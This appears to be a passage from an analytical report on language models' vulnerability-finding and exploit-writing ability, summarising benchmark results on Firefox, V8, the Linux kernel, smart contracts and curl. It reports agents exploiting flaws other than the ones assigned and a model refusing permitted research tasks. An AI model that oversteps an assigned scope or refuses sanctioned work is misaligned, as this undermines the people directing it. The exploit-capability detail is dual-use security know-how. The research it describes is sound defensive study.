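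*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for assessing a software project's risk before anyone finds a backdoor. The method divides an attack like the one on xz into stages and rates the project's risk at each, based partly on whether its maintainers seem legitimate and whether other people audit the code. Risk varied across the 66 important Debian packages tested. The method starts from the attacker's point of view, but it uses a description of how such attacks work, not a working backdoor. A high risk rating doesn't mean that a project contains malicious code, since many honest projects depend on one overworked volunteer.

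Attackers can also build a good record before they attack. Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions, so a reviewer who judged the February 2024 changes by their author's record would have had good reason to trust them.

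## Whether bug finding and exploit writing go together in language models

In 2026, language models began finding accidental flaws in well-tested programs faster than people had. Researchers can then ask the same model to exploit the flaws it found, and the results are the most direct evidence available on whether the two skills go together.

Bug finding and exploit writing partly go together in language models. Models that improve in general tend to get better at both. But a model can be very good at finding flaws in a web browser and still fail almost every time it tries to exploit one. On simpler software, agents often exploit flaws they probably wouldn't have found on their own.

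### Firefox in early 2026

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching the Firefox browser's code and found 22 vulnerabilities. That was more than all sources had reported in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic, which ran the search with Firefox's developer, Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. The model found the first in about twenty minutes. It was a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, so an attacker may be able to fill that memory with something harmful.

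Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had reported to Mozilla and asked the model to write exploits for them. To count as a success, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including its sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one part of the browser.

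This is strong evidence against the constitutive reading, on which recognizing a flaw consists partly in being able to exploit it. Opus 4.6 clearly recognized these flaws but could rarely exploit them. But the model's reports included inputs that made Firefox misbehave, so it had already produced proofs of concept, which are a first step toward an attack. There are also some flaws that no one can turn into a working exploit, so failing to exploit them doesn't indicate a lack of skill.

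A few weeks later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's next model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model wrote working exploits 181 times. It had partial success in 29 more attempts, gaining control of a register, one of the small storage slots a processor works from. This settles part of the second point by showing that at least some of the flaws were exploitable and that Opus 4.6 lacked the skill to exploit them.

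But the 181 figure counts successful attempts, not distinct bugs. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Mythos Preview used only four distinct bugs to run its own code, and Opus 4.6 used one. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still got at least partial control in 85.2% of trials but wrote a full exploit in only 4.4%. The jump in skill was real, but most of the 181 exploits depended on those two bugs.

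A broader test shows the same jump. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tries to crash open-source programs by feeding them automatically generated inputs. Anthropic runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into these programs and grades the worst crash they produce on five levels, from a basic crash to a full hijack, in which the attacker controls what the program does next. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third, and no full hijacks. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, and ten full hijacks.

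Mythos Preview also found flaws that it couldn't turn into working exploits. One was in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart. The flaw lets a malicious customer write to memory outside their own system.

### From a crash to control

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested how far models can get from triggering a flaw toward taking over a program. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the models received a description and the patch that fixed it, so they didn't have to find the flaw themselves. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

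Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into stages, and software checked each one. To trigger a flaw, a model had to make the vulnerable version of V8 misbehave in a way that the repaired version didn't. Next it had to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, then reach memory outside it, and finally run code of its choosing. The checks used new random values on each run, so a model couldn't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

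| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Reached outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
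| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models that triggered more flaws also tended to get further, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the first two columns across the nine models. But Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws without running its own code through any of them. A test that counted only crashes would have made Opus 4.7 look about two thirds as capable as Mythos Preview.

The kind of flaw mattered a lot for the weaker models. They did best on flaws in which V8 treats one type of data as another while running WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs. These flaws involve a small amount of code, which a model can reason about from beginning to end. The weaker models did much worse on flaws in V8's compiler, which require tracking several rounds of optimization and when each one happens. The kind of flaw made little difference for Mythos Preview.

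The results also depended on the set-up. When the researchers' software prompted the models to keep going or to submit what they had, GPT-5.5 gained some control on 22 flaws, compared with 13 without the prompts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 8, compared with 16. With OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 used one flaw to run its own code. A failure under one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model can't write an exploit.

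*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested exploitation on a wider range of software. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and each includes an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. With standard protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Opus 4.6, which had done well at finding flaws in Firefox, succeeded on 15. When the researchers retried the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21.

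Those totals include only exploits that used the flaw the agent had received. Agents often got in another way. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 targets, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw, and Mythos Preview did so in 69 of 226. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one in the task. In rarer cases it decided that the given flaw was a dead end and went looking for new ones. (Wang and colleagues warn that agents may already have known about some flaws in older software.)

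Writing an exploit often involves finding flaws, so there is good reason to expect models that are strong at writing exploits to be strong at finding flaws too, at least in the code they are attacking. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model can find a flaw without going on to exploit it.

Some low scores on this test may have causes other than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, even though the researchers had arranged for the company's filters to be off.

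### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

By July 2026, several of these barriers had fallen. Claude Opus 5 is an especially useful case because Anthropic "did not deliberately train" it on cybersecurity tasks, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, which was better at cyber tasks.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
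| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full hijacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic thinks Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but not as good at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results give this some support. The models had about 830 entry points and no clues about where a flaw might be, so they had to find the flaws themselves. They crashed almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 hijacked 13 and Opus 5 hijacked 4. With counts this small, two equally good models would show a gap that large about one time in 20.

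But even the lowest score above zero on OSS-Fuzz requires an input that crashes the program. A model that found a flaw and explained it correctly, but couldn't trigger it, would score zero. The test therefore measures finding flaws together with the first step of attacking them. These scores don't show how well either model would do if it only had to read the code and point to the mistake.

The two models may also have similar scores because the test is too easy to show a difference between them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes this problem in comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the benchmarks people first used were close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in exploit writing. We don't know how many of the OSS-Fuzz targets a perfect model could crash, so we can't tell whether 80% is near the limit.

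The Firefox results don't support Anthropic's reading, because the test supplies the crashes, which Opus 4.6 had found months earlier. The scores of 87.2% for Opus 5 and 90.0% for Mythos 5 measure how often each model gained at least control of a register, which is already part of exploitation. The test is a good measure of how often a model that gets that far can finish the exploit. Opus 5 finished 131 of 218 times (60%), Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225 times (98%), and Opus 4.8 finished about 13% of the time. Opus 5 is better described as starting exploits nearly as well as Mythos 5 but completing fewer of them.

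The two models were closer on attacks against whole networks. The UK's AISI tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. This version of Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a network with some basic defenses, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model completed an attack on a simulated industrial plant. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they had a way in.

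These networks contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, so an attacker may need fewer difficult new exploits than on V8 or Firefox, which could explain why the gap nearly disappeared. The gap reappeared on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack simulations from the security company Irregular, where Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of the challenges and Opus 5 completed 33.7%.

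On ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six, according to *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card. Like the Firefox results, this suggests that Opus 5 has more trouble with the long final stages of an exploit.

### Exploit skill without exploit training

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of OSS-Fuzz targets that the model could crash about doubled, and its full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench. If Anthropic didn't aim for these gains, then exploit skill came with better coding and reasoning. Carlini and colleagues say this also happened with Mythos Preview, which they say they didn't explicitly train to exploit flaws. AISI sees this as a general trend, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

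Both bug finding and exploit writing improved between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and exploit writing improved much more. This is a problem for anyone hoping that developers can get a better defender simply by building a better general model. Because both skills improved, the comparison doesn't refute the claim that learning to recognize attacks requires learning to carry them out. It doesn't prove that finding flaws requires exploit skill either, since general ability could have improved both. Developers might still be able to hold exploit skill down if they tried, for example by removing attack material from the training data.

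"Did not deliberately train" is also a weaker statement than it may sound. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on public text from the internet, which presumably includes many descriptions of vulnerabilities and exploits, so the model may have been exposed to many attacks without any training exercises in carrying them out. However, reproducing published exploits can't explain everything. An analysis quoted by Anthropic describes an exploit in which Mythos used a technique that had no public documentation.

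General ability doesn't fully explain exploit skill either. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 on many of the system card's tests unrelated to security, and better on some. If exploit skill depended only on general ability, Opus 5 should have written about as many exploits as Mythos 5. Something more specific must account for the rest of the difference, but the card doesn't identify it.

A model's safeguards can also hide its ability to write exploits. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and Mythos is for approved organizations. The model may therefore still be able to do a task that Fable blocks.

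Opus 5's safeguards let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers. This policy is reasonable, but it restricts which requests users can make without changing what the model can do.

### When exploiting looks easier than finding

Other tests seem to contradict the Firefox results. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned its discoverer a reward of between $10 and $30,485. They gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. In the Detect task, the agent had to find a flaw with no hint about what was wrong. In the Exploit task, it received a report describing a particular flaw and had to exploit that flaw.

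| Agent | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% |

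The Detect task required a working exploit, which had to succeed on the vulnerable version of the system and fail on a repaired one, so an agent that noticed a flaw but couldn't exploit it got no credit. The detection and exploitation scores therefore compare exploiting a flaw without help to exploiting one with a full report, rather than finding with exploiting. Every agent exploited far more flaws than it detected, which is expected because the report should help.

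The agent received considerable help in the Exploit task. One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which let a logged-in user delete another user's project because the programmers had forgotten to check whether the user had permission. The agent received a description of the missing check, the project's identification number and a login. It only had to log in and send a request to delete the project. As with the path traversal flaw on the profile page, anyone who understands this flaw is close to being able to exploit it.

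Zhang and colleagues also tried two intermediate levels of help. At one, the agent learned only the general class of the flaw, such as a missing permission check. At the other, it also got the title of the report, which for Lunary revealed that users could delete other people's projects. Agents did better as they got more information. Knowing the class alone nearly doubled the total rewards for the flaws they detected, from $9,700 to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such classes, so an agent could in principle work through the list. In these cases the agents already had the skill to exploit the flaw but had not known what to look for.

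The most striking case is the custom agent with GPT-4.1, which exploited 22 of the 40 flaws when it had a report but detected none without one. Opus 4.6 showed roughly the opposite pattern on Firefox, where it found many flaws but exploited hardly any. These results are decent evidence that neither skill guarantees the other, although GPT-4.1 only had to exploit flaws that somebody else had already explained. The Detect task may also have undercounted successes, since it mostly gave credit for flaws already on the researchers' list.

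### Draining smart contracts

A similar reversal appeared in tests on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark built from professional audits of such programs. In its detection tasks, an agent writes a report on the flaws in a contract. In its exploitation tasks, the agent attacks a copy of the contract and tries to drain its funds. The best detection score was 45.6% and the best exploitation score was 72.2%. (OpenAI's announcement gives 71.0%, apparently from a slightly different version with 117 flaws instead of 120.)

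Those two scores belong to different models. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Opus 4.6 was best at detection and GPT-5.3-Codex at exploitation. The scores also cover different flaws, because the exploitation tasks use only a selected subset. And OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that at least four flaws labeled "high severity" in the benchmark could not be exploited in practice. An agent that sensibly left those out of its report would lose detection points.

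OpenAI's further explanation is that an agent told to drain a contract gets a clear signal when it has succeeded and can keep trying until then, while an agent told to find flaws gets no such signal. Some agents stopped after finding one flaw. Agents searching logs for intruders also lack this signal.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the tests with more combinations of models and agent software. They also collected 22 real attacks from after the models' release, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The table shows four of the agents.

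| Agent | Detection, EVMbench | Exploitation, EVMbench | Detection, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 41.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 37.5% | 20.8% | 30.0% |

Peng and colleagues tested 15 set-ups on both detection and exploitation tasks in EVMbench, and scores on the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.05. In ExploitBench, by contrast, models that triggered more flaws also got further. The exact correlation in EVMbench is unreliable because most set-ups ran only once, several used the same model, and the exploitation tasks covered only 24 flaws.

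Opus 4.6 scored 58.3% at exploiting these contracts within weeks of failing almost completely to exploit Firefox. Draining a contract may take a handful of transactions in the right order, while exploiting a browser requires precise control over the contents of its memory. Attacking different targets clearly takes different skills, so a claim that a model "can't attack" needs to specify the target.

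On the 22 new attacks, the best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but five agents failed in all 110 of their attempts at exploitation. Peng and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the EVMbench team's view that finding flaws is the main obstacle.

It does so only in part, because the agents had to meet very different standards in the two tasks. For detection, they wrote a report, and an AI judge checked whether the right flaw appeared anywhere in it. Wrong suspicions carried no penalty, so a report could list a dozen and still count as a success. For exploitation, the agents got a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack and had six hours to make a profit, with no description of the flaw. They had to work out which of their suspicions was correct and then deal with all the other contracts that the target depended on.

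Most of them never formed a definite plan. They spent their time reading code and looking up the state of the blockchain, or gave up after several transactions failed. In EVMbench's experiments, hints raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%, so many of its failures came from not knowing where the flaw was. The same may be true of some of the 110 failures. Peng and colleagues didn't test this by giving the agents a correct description of each flaw and letting them try again, so their results don't separate the attacks the agents couldn't carry out from the flaws they hadn't really identified.

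## Running a proof of concept to confirm a finding

An agent that lists a dozen suspected flaws and is right about one can score well on a benchmark, but in practice somebody has to check all twelve. Many developers therefore want an input that triggers the flaw before they take a report seriously. A stricter view is that nobody knows a flaw exists until someone has triggered it. If that were true, a defender reviewing code would need to be able to carry out at least the first step of an attack.

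Triggering a flaw in how a program handles memory is an excellent way to confirm it, and is much easier than building a working attack. But this test shows only whether the program misbehaves, and many serious flaws don't cause any misbehavior that a standard tool can detect.

### False reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software relies on it. The project used to pay outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. By 2025 it was receiving a stream of reports, written with language models, that sounded expert and described flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg first made people declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports, and then they stopped admitting it. He tried banning people, who could simply open new accounts, and shaming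 them in public, which helped a little. In January 2026 the project ended its bounty program.

False reports do so much damage because they take almost no effort to write but a lot to check. If one report in 20 is real and each takes two hours to investigate, maintainers spend 40 hours for every real flaw, time that unpaid volunteers may not have.

Models have improved since then, but they still often go wrong when they only read code. Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026), in *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, ran Claude Code with four models on 100 real flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In each of 14,800 runs, the agent received one of 37 sets of written instructions for finding vulnerabilities. It also received the names of the files that developers later changed to repair the flaw, which narrowed the search. The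 agent found the right function in 24.4% of runs, named the right class of flaw in 15.7%, and got the function, the faulty statement and the class all right in 11.1%.

Even when an agent had found the right function and statement, it named the wrong class of flaw 39.4% of the time. Requiring the right class is a strict standard, since a report with the wrong one can still send a maintainer to the right line. Results also varied greatly by kind of flaw. Agents got everything right in 39.5% of runs on flaws that write past the end of a block of memory, where the evidence is usually close together in the code. On locking mistakes, which depend on the order in which different parts of the kernel act, they found the faulty statement in 1.8% of runs.

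Running a test could have ruled out many of the wrong answers, but it wouldn't have found the flaws the agents overlooked. The most common cause of failure, at 29.3%, was that the agent never properly analyzed the relevant code.

### Letting a memory checker decide

Suppose a C program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and never checks the name's length. An agent that suspects this can test it by running the program with a 20-byte name. The last four bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The program may crash, but it may also appear to run normally, so the absence of a crash doesn't prove much.

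AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test copy of a program, detects this mistake by recording which bytes the program may use at any moment and checking each read or write against that record. Here it would stop the program at the seventeenth byte and report the line of code responsible for the write. It can also catch a use after free, because the record changes when the program releases memory. The rule is the same for every C program, so the tool works without information about a program's purpose.

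Someone who receives the 20-byte name can confirm the flaw in a minute without knowing what an attacker would do next.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that in early experiments, models such as GPT-4 read risky parts of the browser's code and raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. Mozilla's newer agents write a test for each suspected bug, run it, and drop the suspicion if they can't reproduce the problem. Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla credits both better models and better software around them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from running the tests.

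Linux developers have seen a similar change. InfoQ (2026) reports that the kernel's security mailing list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and that most of them are now correct. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, says that a second model often filters out false reports by trying to reproduce them. But people still have to do some of the validation. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had several hundred kernel crashes that he hadn't had time to validate, and he was holding them back to avoid burdening the maintainers.

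### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition for programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a system got credit for discovering a flaw only if it submitted an input that triggered it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the August 2025 final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. For about 143 hours, seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organizers had planted.

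A trigger earned one or two points and a working repair earned three to six, because a repair saves developers more time. In the semifinal, a team could score for a repair only if its own system had triggered the flaw. The organizers dropped this condition for the final because it penalized systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them. Instead, they tested each repair against every team's triggers.

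Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits in second place. Much of the gap arose because other teams' systems broke down partway through, so the scores are a poor guide to which team was best at finding flaws. Together, the seven systems also found 25 previously unknown flaws and repaired 12 of them.

Zhang, Park and colleagues afterwards tried ordinary fuzzing, the automatic input generation that OSS-Fuzz uses, and it triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. This is the most useful result for our question because fuzzing involves no understanding of attacks, so triggering a flaw doesn't always take attack ability. Fuzzing triggered 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs.

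The competitors' systems triggered another 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Some could be triggered only by a valid PDF file or spreadsheet, and others only by an input that would still cause trouble after the program had decoded or decompressed it. The systems had to work backwards from the faulty code to an input that reached it. Both attackers and programmers trying to reproduce a customer's bug need this skill.

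A failed proof of concept is weaker evidence than a successful one. One of the planted flaws caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input only once discarded correct findings. Another was an arithmetic overflow, which AddressSanitizer doesn't report. Several teams had included the right checker, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

### A bug, a security flaw or an attack

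Confirming a finding can mean showing that the program misbehaves as the report predicts, that the misbehavior also matters for security, or that someone can also turn it into a working attack.

curl's experience in November 2026 shows how far apart the first two can be. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, and even those were minor. They judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

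Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports were high in quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities. Some of the difference is because curl had recently made its criteria for a vulnerability stricter. His complaint is very different from the one that ended the bounty program.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with Firefox. While Anthropic was checking its first crashes by hand, Mozilla asked it to send all its crashes in bulk, even if some might have nothing to do with security. Anthropic sent 112 reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, including 22 security flaws.

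OpenAI applied the third standard. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a series of agents that look for flaws in the Linux kernel, reproduce them, try to exploit them and write repairs. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives the figures for one run in October 2026 with a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. The agents began with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, or about 75%. For 948 flaws, they wrote an exploit that could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. They also demonstrated 291 flaws that leak information. They reproduced at least 485 other flaws without showing either kind of harm. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per exploit.

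### How much proof defenders need

Mozilla generally rates a flaw's severity without building an exploit. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds memory access that ordinary browsing can trigger, Mozilla rates the flaw as high severity and fixes it. It assumes that someone could exploit any such flaw with enough effort. It therefore probably fixes some flaws that no attacker could use, but it spends its time on repairs instead of arguing about which flaws are dangerous.

 

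Mozilla would also learn very little from failed attempts at an exploit. A company that had used Claude Opus 4.6 to decide which Firefox flaws were harmless would have left some unfixed that the next model exploited within weeks. Although a working exploit proves that a flaw matters, a failed attempt is reassuring only if the defender's model is at least as good at attacking as the attacker.

Exploits are most useful for deciding what to repair first. If the kernel's developers can't deal with 1,724 flaws at once, it helps to know which 948 let an ordinary user take over the machine. The ability to carry out an attack therefore helps defenders even where they don't need it to recognize the flaw.

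Defenders can also test one part of an attack without carrying out the rest. Many of the flaws Mozilla found let an attacker escape from Firefox's sandbox, but a real attacker would first have to take over the process inside it. Mozilla lets its agents rewrite the code that runs inside the sandbox, so the test begins as if the attacker had already taken over that process.

### Flaws that don't crash anything

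A memory checker can't catch a flaw in which the program handles memory correctly but does something else it shouldn't. The curl project disclosed one such flaw involving proxies, which are servers that pass on a user's requests. If a program used curl to log in to one proxy and then switched to a second, curl could send the second proxy the login information meant for the first. The program doesn't crash when this happens, and the user may never notice.

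Such flaws are common. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most memory mistakes, would probably have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026 up to November. A memory checker would presumably have missed most of the other 67.

To confirm the proxy flaw, a tester first has to know that login information for one server must never go to another. The tester can then simply set up two proxies, switch between them and check what the second one receives. The missing permission check in Lunary is just as easy to test for someone who knows that users may delete only their own projects, and that test involves nearly every step of the attack. In both cases the hard part is knowing the rule, which requires understanding what the software is for.

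Sometimes a defender can't run a proof of concept yet. Mozilla found that a hijacked part of Firefox could send any image to the browser's more privileged main process, which would decode it. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, and nobody had shown that it did. Mozilla treated it as a security bug anyway, because the main process shouldn't have trusted the image. A defender who insisted on a working attack would have had to wait until someone found a flaw in the decoder.

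### Confirming a flaw without running the program

A proof can replace a test, as when Blain and Noiseux used a solver to find flaws. But Python's own protections blocked one of the flaws they had proved, so a proof is reliable only if it accurately describes the system the program runs on.

Judgment without either a proof or a test is less reliable. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers gave the systems 13 warnings from code-scanning tools, eight valid and five false. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgment judged 10 and 9 of them correctly, barely better than the 8 they would have scored by calling every warning valid. The systems that looked for a matching trigger could confirm a warning but never reject one, and Team Atlanta's system wrongly matched triggers to two of the false warnings.

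Trail of Bits combines the two approaches in a system that searches for variants of known flaws. According to OpenAI, specialized agents assess each candidate and filter out likely mistakes, then security engineers confirm the strongest candidates by hand.

People also have to check repairs, because a repair can stop the trigger from working without removing the flaw. Zhang, Park and colleagues had two AI tools repair the competition's flaws and kept the repairs that passed every automatic test, including the original trigger. Experts then read these repairs and found that 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

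In one project, three of the competing systems repaired flaws that they had never triggered. The same memory mistake appeared in five places within one long function. Some of the systems recognized the pattern and fixed every instance together, without needing to trigger each one.

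## From explaining an attack to rebuilding it

Developers who fix a flaw usually publish a description of it so that users know to update, but attackers can read it too. A language model that explains a flaw might help attackers in the same way, or might be able to carry out the attack itself. How much an explanation helps depends on how detailed it is and on what the reader can add. Given both a description and the faulty code, recent models can often write a proof of concept, but they still usually fail to turn a memory flaw into control of a program.

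### Levels of detail

*PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flaw that developers fixed in 2018 in dirty-json, a free JavaScript package for reading badly formatted data. The least detailed explanation gives only the kind of flaw, which is denial of service. Certain text makes the program too slow to use. A slightly fuller explanation also names the affected component, which divides text into units such as numbers and quoted phrases.

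The faulty logic was in a pattern for recognizing quoted text. The pattern looked for any number of groups of characters, and each group could be any length. There are four ways to divide the letters "abc" into groups (abc, a-bc, ab-c and a-b-c), and 2^(n−1) ways to divide n letters. If the text turns out not to fit the pattern, the program may try every division before giving up. With 30 letters, that is 2^29 divisions, or more than 500 million. The developers changed the pattern so that each group was a single character, and titled the change "(probably) fixed REDOS issues". (ReDoS is the usual name for this kind of flaw, so the title alone revealed it.)

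Understanding the faulty logic isn't quite enough to trigger it. Tran and colleagues show three failed attempts by PoCGen, an earlier system that writes proofs of concept. The first used a long text but left out the backslashes it needed. The second left out the function the package calls to return its results, and the third was too short. That function has nothing to do with security, and any programmer who had used the package would probably have known about it.

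| Level of detail | In dirty-json | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of flaw | Some text makes the program very slow | Judging how much harm is possible | Narrowing the search |
| Affected component | The part that divides up text | Checking whether their own software uses it | Knowing which code to read |
| Faulty logic | A pattern with repetition inside repetition | Repairing it and finding similar mistakes | Working out what input to try |
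| Triggering condition | Long quoted text with backslashes | Blocking such text until the repair is ready | Writing a proof of concept |
| Proof of concept | A short program that sends the package such text | Confirming the flaw and testing the repair | A starting point for an attack |
| Reliable attack | Repeatedly slowing down a real service that uses the package | Deciding how urgent the repair is | The attack itself |

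To repair a flaw, defenders mostly need to understand the faulty logic and have a way to test it. A reliable attack adds little, though it may help them persuade a manager to act. Attackers do need a reliable attack, and an explanation of the path traversal flaw on the profile page brings them much closer to one than an explanation of a memory flaw in a browser does.

### Rebuilding attacks from public descriptions

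*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early experiment on this, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave agents 15 publicly known flaws, 14 of them from CVE entries. With the published descriptions, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, although only 40% of individual attempts worked. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Agents using nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions. The researchers checked each success by hand.

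Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, so finding flaws was not its only difficulty. With the descriptions, it failed on only two flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least two of the four it had identified but not exploited without them. The descriptions presumably included more than the identity of the flaw, such as which page to attack. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found more detailed accounts than the CVE entries.

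*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what was missing. The researchers chose 100 known flaws in web applications and gave two models increasing amounts of information about each. People ran every proof of concept on a test copy of the application. A model succeeded only if all three of its attempts worked, a much stricter standard than the one success in five attempts that Fang and colleagues required.

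| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
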